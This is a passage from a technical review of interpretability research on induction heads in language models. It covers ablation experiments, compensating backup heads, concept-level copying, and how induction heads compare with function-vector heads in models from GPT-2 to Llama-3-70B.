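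After the removal of a single context-matching head, head 4 in layer 13, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right kind of block. A previous-token head can thus do more than supply the one-token match in the standard account of induction. The remaining heads evidently supplied enough information for that match, much as the remaining heads in GPT-2 small did when Wang removed one previous-token head.

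Saanum and colleagues then removed every head for which the classifier was more than 85 percent accurate. Prediction accuracy fell sharply, and the induction heads attended to the right successor less often. Removing the same number of heads that carried little of this information had a much smaller effect. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

These heads don't necessarily have high prefix-matching scores, but copying depends on them whenever there is more than one earlier match. Ablating only high-scoring heads will miss their contribution. If an ablation does remove them, the result may look like evidence for induction heads.

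### Copying nonsense and copying meaning

A model can copy random tokens only one at a time, but it can also copy meaningful text by its meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, distinguishes token-level induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

It identified both kinds of head by their causal effects rather than their attention. To test a head for token copying, the researchers ran the model on a repeated random sequence and saved the head's output near the end. They then inserted that output into a run where the earlier copy contained different tokens and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

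For concept copying, they ended the sequence with a word made of several tokens and measured the effect on its second token instead of its first. "Waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head makes "ax" more likely before the model has produced "w", it probably carries information about the whole word.

In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with how strongly a head attended to the next token in a random sequence, which is essentially its prefix-matching score. Ranking heads by the two scores would therefore select overlapping but not identical sets. Concept-level heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models often store the word's full meaning.

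The researchers then mean-ablated the top heads of each kind and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform.

| Task in Llama-2-7B | Without token-level heads | Without concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating words into English | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

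The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it had two ways to copy them. Ordinary words are therefore a poor test of whether token-level heads matter. Results in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B were similar, but removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects. The difference between the two ablations was also smaller for single-token words, where token-level heads may help with translation too.

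On longer passages, however, models without their token-level heads produced the paraphrasing described earlier. Llama-2-7B, for example, dropped a phrase from a literary sentence and moved others around. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a list comprehension, which is more compact. The paper compares this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" as "parrot" because they can access a word's meaning but not its spelling.

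Another experiment tested what information the concept-level heads carry. The researchers saved the outputs of 80 of these heads as Llama-2-7B translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed the meaning of the model's answer without changing its language, which is good evidence that these heads carry something more abstract than a token.

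An ablation that stops a model from copying random tokens may leave most of its ability to reuse meaningful text intact. Even if a model can still copy an English sentence after an ablation, its token-level induction heads may have contributed heavily to that copying beforehand.

### How researchers find hidden backup heads

Compensation makes it hard to tell whether an ablated head was unimportant or whether another head replaced it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for replacement heads, starting from a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, are mainly responsible for promoting her name.

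In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing the three name movers lowers this lead by only 0.28. When they are missing, the combined direct contribution to the lead from eight backup heads, which earlier researchers had identified, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups alone lowers the lead by only 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30.

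A backup that does nothing until another head fails looks exactly like an irrelevant head if researchers only ablate heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate twice:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure how much the logits change.
2. Remove the known important heads.
3. Remove the candidate as well and measure how much the logits change this time.
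4. Subtract the first change from the second.

If $S$ is the set of known heads and $u$ is the candidate, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_{\{u\}})$$

where $z$ stands for the intact model's logits, a subscript shows which heads are missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. It gives more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely, and ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, because such a shift leaves the probabilities the same. A backup whose effect grows from 0 to 2 gets a score of 2. An irrelevant head gets 0, and so does a head whose effect is 2 both times, since it was equally important all along.

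The method ranked the known backup higher in 94 percent of pairs made up of a known backup and another head. Ranking heads by their separate effects in the intact model did so in 60 percent, not much better than chance. Four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight candidates. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the method ranked the known backup higher in only about 40 percent of pairs, so it had responded to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

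They also tested whether the heads they found compensate for the missing name movers. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the top eight candidates at their values in the intact model, which prevented these heads from responding. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

### Backup heads for induction

The evidence for induction heads is less direct, because researchers have no established list of backups to check against. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, and used their method to choose ten more. They then removed all 14 and measured how much the log-probability of the correct tokens fell on new repeated sequences.

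The fall was between 1.9 and 22 times as large as the fall from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. Copying in every model therefore depended on heads outside the top four. This does not prove that the extra heads were dormant before the top four were removed, since removing heads that had contributed equally all along would also make the fall larger.

Two comparisons suggest that many of the extra heads were not hard to find. Ablating the ten heads with the next-highest induction scores did more damage than ablating the new method's choices in three of the eight models, and more than ablating random heads in all eight. Choosing heads by their individual effects in the intact model also led to more damage than the new method in three models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, ablating the new method's choices did about six times as much damage as either simpler alternative.

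Gong and colleagues tested compensation more directly in GPT-2 small by holding heads' outputs fixed after removing induction heads. The heads their method ranked highly tended to compensate more, but the correlation was only 0.19. Induction heads probably do compensate for one another, but this method does not yet predict well which heads will do so.

### When a small effect counts against the score

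The 3.6 percent in GPT-2 large is evidence that the model can copy without those five heads. It does not show that the prefix-matching score picked the wrong heads, because those heads may still copy, and the model may still need high-scoring heads as a group.

Removing five heads also removes a different share of each model's heads, from 3.5 percent in GPT-2 small to only 0.7 percent in GPT-2 large. This can't be the whole explanation, because five heads are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B, where removing them eliminated 41.3 percent of the gain. Copying is evidently spread across more heads in some models than in others.

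The instruction-tuned Qwen model is a good counterexample to the inference that a small ablation effect means the score fails to find heads that matter. The score would have appeared useless for this purpose if it had been judged only by removing the model's top ten heads.

If researchers attribute every small effect of ablation to compensation by unseen backup heads, no ablation could count against the score. They can test this explanation by removing progressively more heads and by freezing the ones that remain. If the model still copied repeated text in both tests, the score would have missed the heads that the model relies on.

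The published ablations of GPT-2 large removed either five heads or a community of 184, with no sizes in between. Removing the community eliminated the gain even with its four top-scoring induction heads left in place, but it also severely damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. Removing the top 10, 20 and 40 heads by score, with random heads from the same layers as a control, would show whether GPT-2 large copies with many induction heads or with heads that the score does not detect.

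## Few-shot tasks in models of 8 to 66 billion parameters

Few-shot tasks are a harder test of the prefix-matching score than copying random tokens, because the model must decide which of several earlier answers applies to a new case. Crosbie and Shutova ran this test on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and found that removing the 1 percent of heads with the highest scores usually hurt performance much more than removing random heads. In larger models, researchers either have not removed the high-scoring heads as a group or have chosen heads differently.

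### Letter patterns and word pairs

Crosbie and Shutova designed several tasks that a model can't solve from what it learned in training. In the letter tasks, the model has to label a sequence "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it consists of random letters. The pattern is A B A B in the Repetition task, A B B B in Recursion and A B C B A in Centre-embedding. A Repetition prompt might contain "P L P L" labelled Foo and "D Y P A" labelled Bar, then end with "J E J E" for the model to label.

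In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on the categories of the two words. For example, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". In this version, either word is enough to determine the label. A four-way version adds "Mur" for furniture with an animal and "Res" for a fruit with a profession, so the model has to use both words.

Literal matching gives limited help with the two-label word pairs, because Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples like "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark". They did not exclude such examples from the four-way version. Literal matching may also help with the letter tasks. The random sequences they print contain no repeated letters, so a model could learn to answer Foo whenever a letter appears twice.

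The researchers took whichever of the possible labels the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Without examples, both models scored about 50 percent on the two-label tasks, so any accuracy above that came from the examples. But a model too badly damaged to write sensible text would also score about 50 percent, so the random controls are especially important.

### Removing 1 and 3 percent of the heads

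Crosbie and Shutova mean-ablated the top 1 and 3 percent of heads and compared the results with layer-matched random controls. These percentages correspond to about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 examples in the prompt for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-way task.

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
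|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B: Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B: Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B: word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B: four-way word pairs | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B: Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
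| InternLM2-20B: Recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2-20B: Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B: word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B: four-way word pairs | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On the Repetition task, the intact Llama model scores 91.3 percent, 41.3 percentage points above chance. Removing ten induction heads lowers accuracy by 31.6 points to 59.7 percent, a loss of about three quarters of what the model had gained from the examples. Removing ten random heads lowers it by only 5.4 points, about an eighth of the gain. In InternLM2-20B, removing 23 induction heads lowers accuracy from 88.1 to 73.4 percent, a loss of about 39 percent of the gain, while removing random heads lowers it by 1.2 points.

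The larger ablation reduces Llama's accuracy on the letter tasks almost to chance, but InternLM2's barely changes when the number of ablated heads rises from 23 to 69. InternLM2 evidently has other ways to solve these tasks, which could include induction heads with lower scores. But on the four-way word pairs, the same increase lowers its accuracy from 67.9 to 41.3 percent.

Accuracy can also hide an effect in the word-pair results. With five examples, removing Llama's top ten heads lowers accuracy from 83.1 to 72.1 percent, while removing random heads lowers it only to 82.1 percent. With ten examples, removing the top ten heads lowers accuracy only from 99.4 to 96.2 percent, probably because the extra examples give the right label a large enough lead that it usually still wins.

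The accuracies are more reliable than the differences printed beside them. The paper reports that Llama's accuracy on five-shot Repetition fell by 6.4 points, but the drop from 67.3 to 61.9 is 5.4 points. Its text also gives 18.3 points as the largest drop on ten-shot word pairs, but that figure comes from the attention-knockout experiment. Removing 3 percent of the heads lowered accuracy by 30.0 points on one set of word pairs and 32.2 on the other.

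Crosbie and Shutova also tried zero ablation. Llama scored 59.5 percent on Repetition without its top ten induction heads, almost the same as with mean ablation. For the control, they now drew random heads from any layer except the last. Removing 3 percent of the heads this way left accuracy at 91.2 percent, compared with 79.7 percent for the earlier layer-matched control. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of layers, since the type of ablation made little difference for the induction heads. The layers with many induction heads seem to contain other heads that matter for the task, and without layer matching, some of their importance would have been attributed to induction.

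### Blocking only the induction links

Crosbie and Shutova also used attention knockout to block only the induction links of the top heads, leaving the heads themselves in place. In the word-pair tasks, they blocked attention from each token to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. For example, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. They also blocked the equivalent links for colons, labels and line breaks, which were the only links they blocked in the letter tasks.

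The table compares the two interventions on the top 3 percent of heads, with the same numbers of examples as before.

| Task | Llama-3-8B: heads removed | Llama-3-8B: links blocked | InternLM2-20B: heads removed | InternLM2-20B: links blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 51.5 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Recursion | 52.9 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| Centre-embedding | 50.7 | 52.3 | 60.2 | 54.3 |
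| Word pairs | 69.4 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 83.3 |
| Four-way word pairs | 40.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 | 37.4 |

In Llama, blocking the links caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads caused, except on the ten-shot word pairs, where it caused a little over half. This is good evidence that the heads' contribution depends largely on these links.

The knockout also helps to explain the letter results. Blocking links in Llama's top ten heads lowered its Repetition score by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removing the heads, even though the knockout left most links between letters intact, including those within the sequence the model had to label. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from disrupting the heads' use of the prompt's labels and layout, rather than from the model failing to detect repeated letters, as in "J E J E".

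In InternLM2-20B, blocking the links did more damage than removing the heads in every test. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern to work. Another likely reason for the greater damage is that knockout shifts a head's attention to other tokens. The resulting output may disrupt later layers more than the average output used in mean ablation.

Blocking equally many other links in the same heads, or the same links in random heads, would help to separate these explanations, but Crosbie and Shutova report neither control. Even with these controls, knockout could not distinguish copying a label from using it to identify the task.

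Crosbie and Shutova looked at the attention patterns of Llama's five highest-scoring heads on word pairs. At the last colon in a prompt, the top head attended mainly to the earlier labels, especially the correct one. At the end of "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits. The head could therefore match words by category, although its score only measured how well it matched identical tokens. The preference for labels was clearest in later layers and did not appear in every case.

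### Language tasks and the benefit from examples

Models can often answer ordinary language tasks without examples, so Crosbie and Shutova measured how much examples helped. They subtracted accuracy with no examples from accuracy with ten and called the difference the "ICL benefit". If an ablation lowers both accuracies equally, the benefit does not change.

The experiments used seven datasets. The task in SUBJ is to decide whether a sentence expresses an opinion, in SST-2 whether a film review is positive, and in ETHOS whether a comment contains hate speech. In RTE the task is to decide whether one text supports another, in WiC whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in WSC whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. The task in BoolQ is to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage.

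The benefits below, in percentage points, follow from the accuracies in their appendix.

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: SUBJ | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3-8B: ETHOS | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B: WiC | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B: RTE | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
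| Llama-3-8B: SST-2 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B: BoolQ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | −5.8 | 5.1 |
| InternLM2-20B: SUBJ | 20.3 | 11.9 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| InternLM2-20B: RTE | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| InternLM2-20B: ETHOS | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

SUBJ gives the clearest result because both models gain at least 20 points from examples. Removing ten induction heads from Llama eliminates 64 percent of this benefit, while removing ten random heads eliminates 12 percent. The ablation hardly changes Llama's accuracy without examples, so the damage seems specific to learning from them.

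Percentages are misleading when the original benefit from examples is small. Crosbie and Shutova report that Llama lost 113 percent of its benefit on SST-2, but this is only 2.5 points. On BoolQ, removing random heads appears to increase the benefit from 1.8 to 5.2 points, mainly because it lowers accuracy without examples.

ETHOS is an exception in Llama, where removing induction heads slightly increased the benefit from examples and removing random heads reduced it. In InternLM2, examples had raised accuracy on ETHOS by only 0.6 points, so there was little benefit to lose. On WSC, examples did not help Llama. They did help InternLM2, but removing a random 3 percent of heads reduced that benefit more than removing induction heads did. Crosbie and Shutova attribute this partly to the random ablation raising accuracy without examples.

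According to the paper's abstract, few-shot performance after ablation is close to performance without examples. This is roughly true of Llama on RTE, where it scored 72.6 percent with ten heads ablated and ten examples, while the intact model scored 71.1 percent without examples. The claim is too strong for SUBJ, where examples still raised Llama's score by 8.0 points and InternLM2's by 11.9.

Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more when the labels had no meaning. With "Positive" and "Negative" as the labels for SST-2, removing ten induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 94.6 to 92.5 percent. With "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels, accuracy fell from 94.0 to 70.7 percent, but only to 93.0 percent when random heads were removed instead. A model can use its training to label reviews "Positive" or "Negative" without learning much from the examples, but it can only learn from the prompt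 that "Foo" means positive.

With meaningless labels, an effect also appeared on ETHOS, where Llama's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 51.4 percent without its top ten heads and to 62.3 percent without random heads. With these labels, InternLM2 lost 18.4 points on RTE without its top heads and 2.4 points without random heads. But removing its top heads lowered its accuracy on SST-2 only from 94.1 to 93.4 percent, so even with meaningless labels the effect depends on the model and the task.

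These results show that some of the highest-scoring heads matter for few-shot learning, but induction may not be the only reason. Some of the removed heads may also be function-vector heads, which *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found to matter more for few-shot accuracy.

### Removing one to ten heads from Llama-3.1-8B

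In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) rebuilt the letter and word-pair tasks and removed smaller groups of heads from Llama-3.1-8B by setting the attention weights of the highest-scoring heads to zero. They measured recall separately for Foo and Bar, as the share of each label's sequences that the model labelled correctly. They took the model's next token as its answer, so a token that was neither label counted as wrong.

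They report that removing one head made little difference to recall on Foo sequences, while removing three or more caused it to collapse. The figures they quote for three or more heads also appear in their table for 3 percent of heads, or about 31, so it is uncertain how many heads were removed. In their conclusion, they call the loss from removing 1 percent, or about ten heads, modest, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse after three. The results for 3 percent are safer to use. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt.

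| Task | Foo sequences | Bar sequences | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 |
| Recursion | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29 |
| Centre-embedding | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 |
| Word pairs, first set | −53.1 | +3.2 | −25 |
| Word pairs, second set | −63.2 | +18.3 | −22 |

Without these heads, the model's recall on the patterns fell by 77 points, to nearly zero, but it became more likely to label random sequences correctly. At least part of the change was therefore a shift towards answering Bar. Each task contains equally many sequences of each kind, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. Accuracy fell by only 19 to 31 points, somewhat less than the 30 to 40 points that Crosbie and Shutova found when they removed the same share of heads from Llama-3-8B.

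Some of the damage was more general. As Doan and colleagues removed more heads, the improvement on random letter sequences shrank, and they found the model producing broken outputs. Crosbie and Shutova would not have seen this in their accuracies, because they compared only the probabilities of the allowed labels. Llama-2-13B behaved much like Llama-3.1-8B, while recall in Qwen2.5-7B changed more smoothly.

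Doan and colleagues also found that the model needed certain MLP neurons to recognise the patterns. They chose 250 neurons, all in the last fifth of the layers, that became more active when the model began to repeat itself. With ten examples, removing these neurons lowered recall on Foo sequences by 38 to 68 points. Removing the induction heads as well lowered recall by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. The researchers suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate these neurons. The larger joint effect fits this explanation, but also fits two mechanisms that work partly in parallel.

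### Importance and overlap in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues studied a much larger model. They first looked for the heads that mattered most, then checked whether those heads had high induction scores. They tested the model with zero, one or five examples on 14 tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and several of the language tasks that Crosbie and Shutova later used.

Testing each head separately would have required 4,608 ablations for every task. Bansal and colleagues instead estimated each head's importance from the gradient of the loss:

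$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a task's prompts. The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when the head's output changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the output estimates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. For example, if a head's output is 2 and the loss rises by 0.1 nats for each unit removed, the estimate is 0.2 nats. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every head at once.

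The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the head's output is reduced to zero, which may be far from true. Like single-head ablation, it can underestimate the importance of heads that other heads could replace. Because the score is an absolute value, a head that makes predictions worse can score as highly as one that makes them better.

To check whether low-ranked heads were unimportant, Bansal and colleagues removed them in steps of 10 percent, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70 percent of the heads, or roughly 3,200. On two tasks, accuracy without examples in the prompt was higher at that point than in the intact model. Removing feedforward layers lowered accuracy sooner. Without examples, the model could lose about 20 percent of these layers before average accuracy fell, but with examples, accuracy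 began to fall sharply after 10 percent.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to be important. Scores were also generally higher for heads that were important when the prompt included examples than for heads that were important without them, as we would expect if induction heads help the model learn from examples. The important heads in the two settings still overlapped a lot. The average rank correlation between importance with no examples and with five was 0.37, compared with 0.41 between one example and five.

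This overlap is weaker evidence than an ablation of the high-scoring heads. It shows that many of these heads also have large gradients on the tasks, but a head could be important for another function, such as recognising the type of question. Bansal and colleagues removed the least important heads first, so most of the induction heads stayed in place until late in the experiment.

Their results even suggest that the model could do without part of its prefix matching. Accuracy held up until about 70 percent of the heads were gone, although the sum of the remaining heads' prefix-matching scores began to fall steeply after 40 percent. But losing many low-scoring heads can lower a sum over thousands of heads, so this doesn't show whether any strong induction heads were dispensable. A direct test would be to remove the 46 heads with the highest scores, the top 1 percent, and compare the result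 with removing 46 random heads from the same layers.

### Ablations above 20 billion parameters

Researchers have since removed induction heads from models larger than 20 billion parameters, but no published study appears to have chosen those heads by their prefix-matching scores on random tokens. InternLM2-20B is therefore the largest model in which that score is known to have been tested directly on few-shot tasks.

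*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) ablates induction heads in models including Llama-3-70B, the largest model to have had its induction heads ablated, however the heads were chosen. The paper also ablates previous-token heads and random heads. The table gives average accuracy across the paper's datasets, in percent.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
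|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 66.2 | 1.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 75.1 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.8 | 1.2 | 23.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 0.9 | 26.9 | 77.9 |

In the two larger models, removing random heads did little harm, so the effect of removing induction heads is clearly specific to those heads. The evidence for this is weaker in the two smaller models, where removing random heads alone lowered performance by 27 to 30 points.

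An accuracy below 2 percent is much worse than guessing. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, explain how this can happen. They removed 3 percent of the heads from models of up to 34 billion parameters and measured how often the model's answer was one of the labels in the prompt. They used seven classification datasets on which guessing among the labels would be right about 40 percent of the time. In Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the model stopped answering with any of the labels. The 70-billion-parameter model may have failed for the same reason. Crosbie and Shutova's method always chooses one of the allowed labels, so it would not detect this kind of failure, and the accuracy losses they report must come from the model preferring the wrong label.

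Yang, Cho and Inoue scored heads on few-shot prompts with eight examples, rather than on random tokens. They measured how strongly each head attended from the final colon to the example labels. They cite the earlier paper for this approach, so its induction heads were probably chosen in a similar way. This method finds heads that follow the induction rule on these prompts, because the labels come after earlier colons. But it also finds any head that attends to labels for another reason, such as their meaning.

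Removing the heads that read the labels most also makes a large effect more likely, because it may leave the model without information about which labels it can use. The result in Llama-3-70B is strong evidence that reading the labels matters in a large model, but it doesn't show that a test on random tokens would have found the same heads.

An experiment on the same model suggests that it might not. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B two examples of an abstract pattern, either A B A or A B B, and asked it to complete a third. Every example used different random tokens, so the model could not find the answer by copying what had followed the same token earlier. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

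To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same token played the role of A in one and B in the other. They copied each head's output from one prompt to the other and measured how far the model's answer changed to match the new role. Some heads in the middle layers carried information about whether A or B should come next. When the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects first, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the model's heads to lower it as much when they started with the heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects.

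Yang, Campbell and colleagues also computed every head's prefix-matching score on repeated blocks of 50 random tokens. The correlation between this score and the effect on the abstract pattern was only 0.13, so for this task the score would have been a poor guide to the heads that carry the rule. They did not remove the heads with high prefix-matching scores, so some of those heads may still be necessary for another step, such as retrieving the answer token.

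## Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

When removing a head with a high prefix-matching score hurts few-shot accuracy, the reason may not be induction. Some heads, now called function-vector (FV) heads, carry information about which task the prompt demonstrates, and a few of them also score highly on repeated random tokens. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt used this test to identify FV heads, then removed FV heads and induction heads separately. They concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads, especially in larger models, and that earlier ablations had attributed some of the FV heads' effect to induction.

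### How the function-vector score is computed

Suppose the task is to give antonyms. A normal prompt might contain "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early: late", and end with "big:". A shuffled prompt has the same words but mixes up the answers, as in "hot: late", "tall: cold" and "early: short", so the model has less evidence that it should give an antonym. The score measures how far a single head can make up for the missing evidence:

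1. Run the model on many normal prompts for the task and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the right answer, here "small".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 1.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second, and average the result over many prompts and tasks.

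As a formula, the score of head $h$ is

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(y \mid \tilde{x};\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a shuffled prompt for task $t$, $y$ is the right answer, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is its average on normal prompts. If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 10 to 14 percent, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. That would be a high score. The best head in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged about 0.053, and the best in Llama-2-70B about 0.037.

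Several heads together have a much larger effect. Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, or 100 in Llama-2-70B, and called the sum the task's function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model as it processed prompts with no examples. On questions that each model could answer with ten examples, GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and Llama-2-70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent with it.

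The induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens, without any intervention, while the FV score measures how a head's output affects the model's answers on real tasks. The averaging in step 1 also removes most of what an induction head would contribute. If a head promotes "cold" on one prompt and "late" on another, its average output promotes neither word strongly. A head could therefore be essential for copying answers out of prompts and still have an FV score near zero.

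### Two scores, mostly different heads

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. They compared the top 2 percent of heads by each score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The FV heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

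An overlap of 5 to 15 percent is small, but it is more than chance would produce. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set contains 20, so this overlap means one to three shared heads, while two random sets would share 0.4 on average. In the smallest models, the sets are too small for the comparison to mean much. In Pythia-70M, each set has one head, so the overlap can only be 0 or 100 percent.

The two scores are also related outside the top 2 percent. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly by FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. A head in that range may still do little induction, because most heads do almost none. In Llama-3-8B, which was not among the 12 models, a head at the 95th percentile would have a prefix-matching score below 0.3.

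The relationship between induction heads and FV heads probably comes partly from where they attend. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's top ten FV heads attended mostly to the example answers in few-shot prompts. An induction head at the last colon would do the same. But on repeated random tokens, only three of the ten had high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). Those three appear to act as both induction heads and FV heads, while the others attend to example answers without matching identical tokens in general.

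FV heads also overlap with concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words by their meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that, in each model, the same head had the highest score for both types. As groups, however, the heads had different functions. Inserting the outputs of concept-level heads from another translation prompt changed which word the model translated. Inserting the outputs of FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made Llama-2-7B translate the original word into English instead of Russian.

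### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1 and 20 percent of each model's heads, choosing those with the highest induction scores, those with the highest FV scores, or a random set. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 held-out tasks, using 100 prompts per task. The tasks included translating words, naming a person's occupation, capitalising the second letter of a word, picking the first item from a list, and keeping track of which items in a prompt belonged together.

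Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had also found. When Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads, the two ablations had more similar effects, but the two sets of heads also overlapped more. If FV heads typically rank between 50th and 100th by induction score, removing the top 10 percent by induction score will remove many of them.

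Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion to separate the two kinds of head. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 percent by FV score and took the head with the next-highest induction score instead. Likewise, when they removed FV heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 percent by induction score and took the next one by FV score.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects. The main findings held when Yin and Steinhardt used zero ablation or replaced each head's output with that of another randomly chosen head.

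FV scores showed no clear trend with model size, so they do not explain why FV heads matter more in larger models. The scores were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads are large for the size of the model, and low in both Pythia-70M and Llama-2-7B.

### The reverse result for token-loss difference

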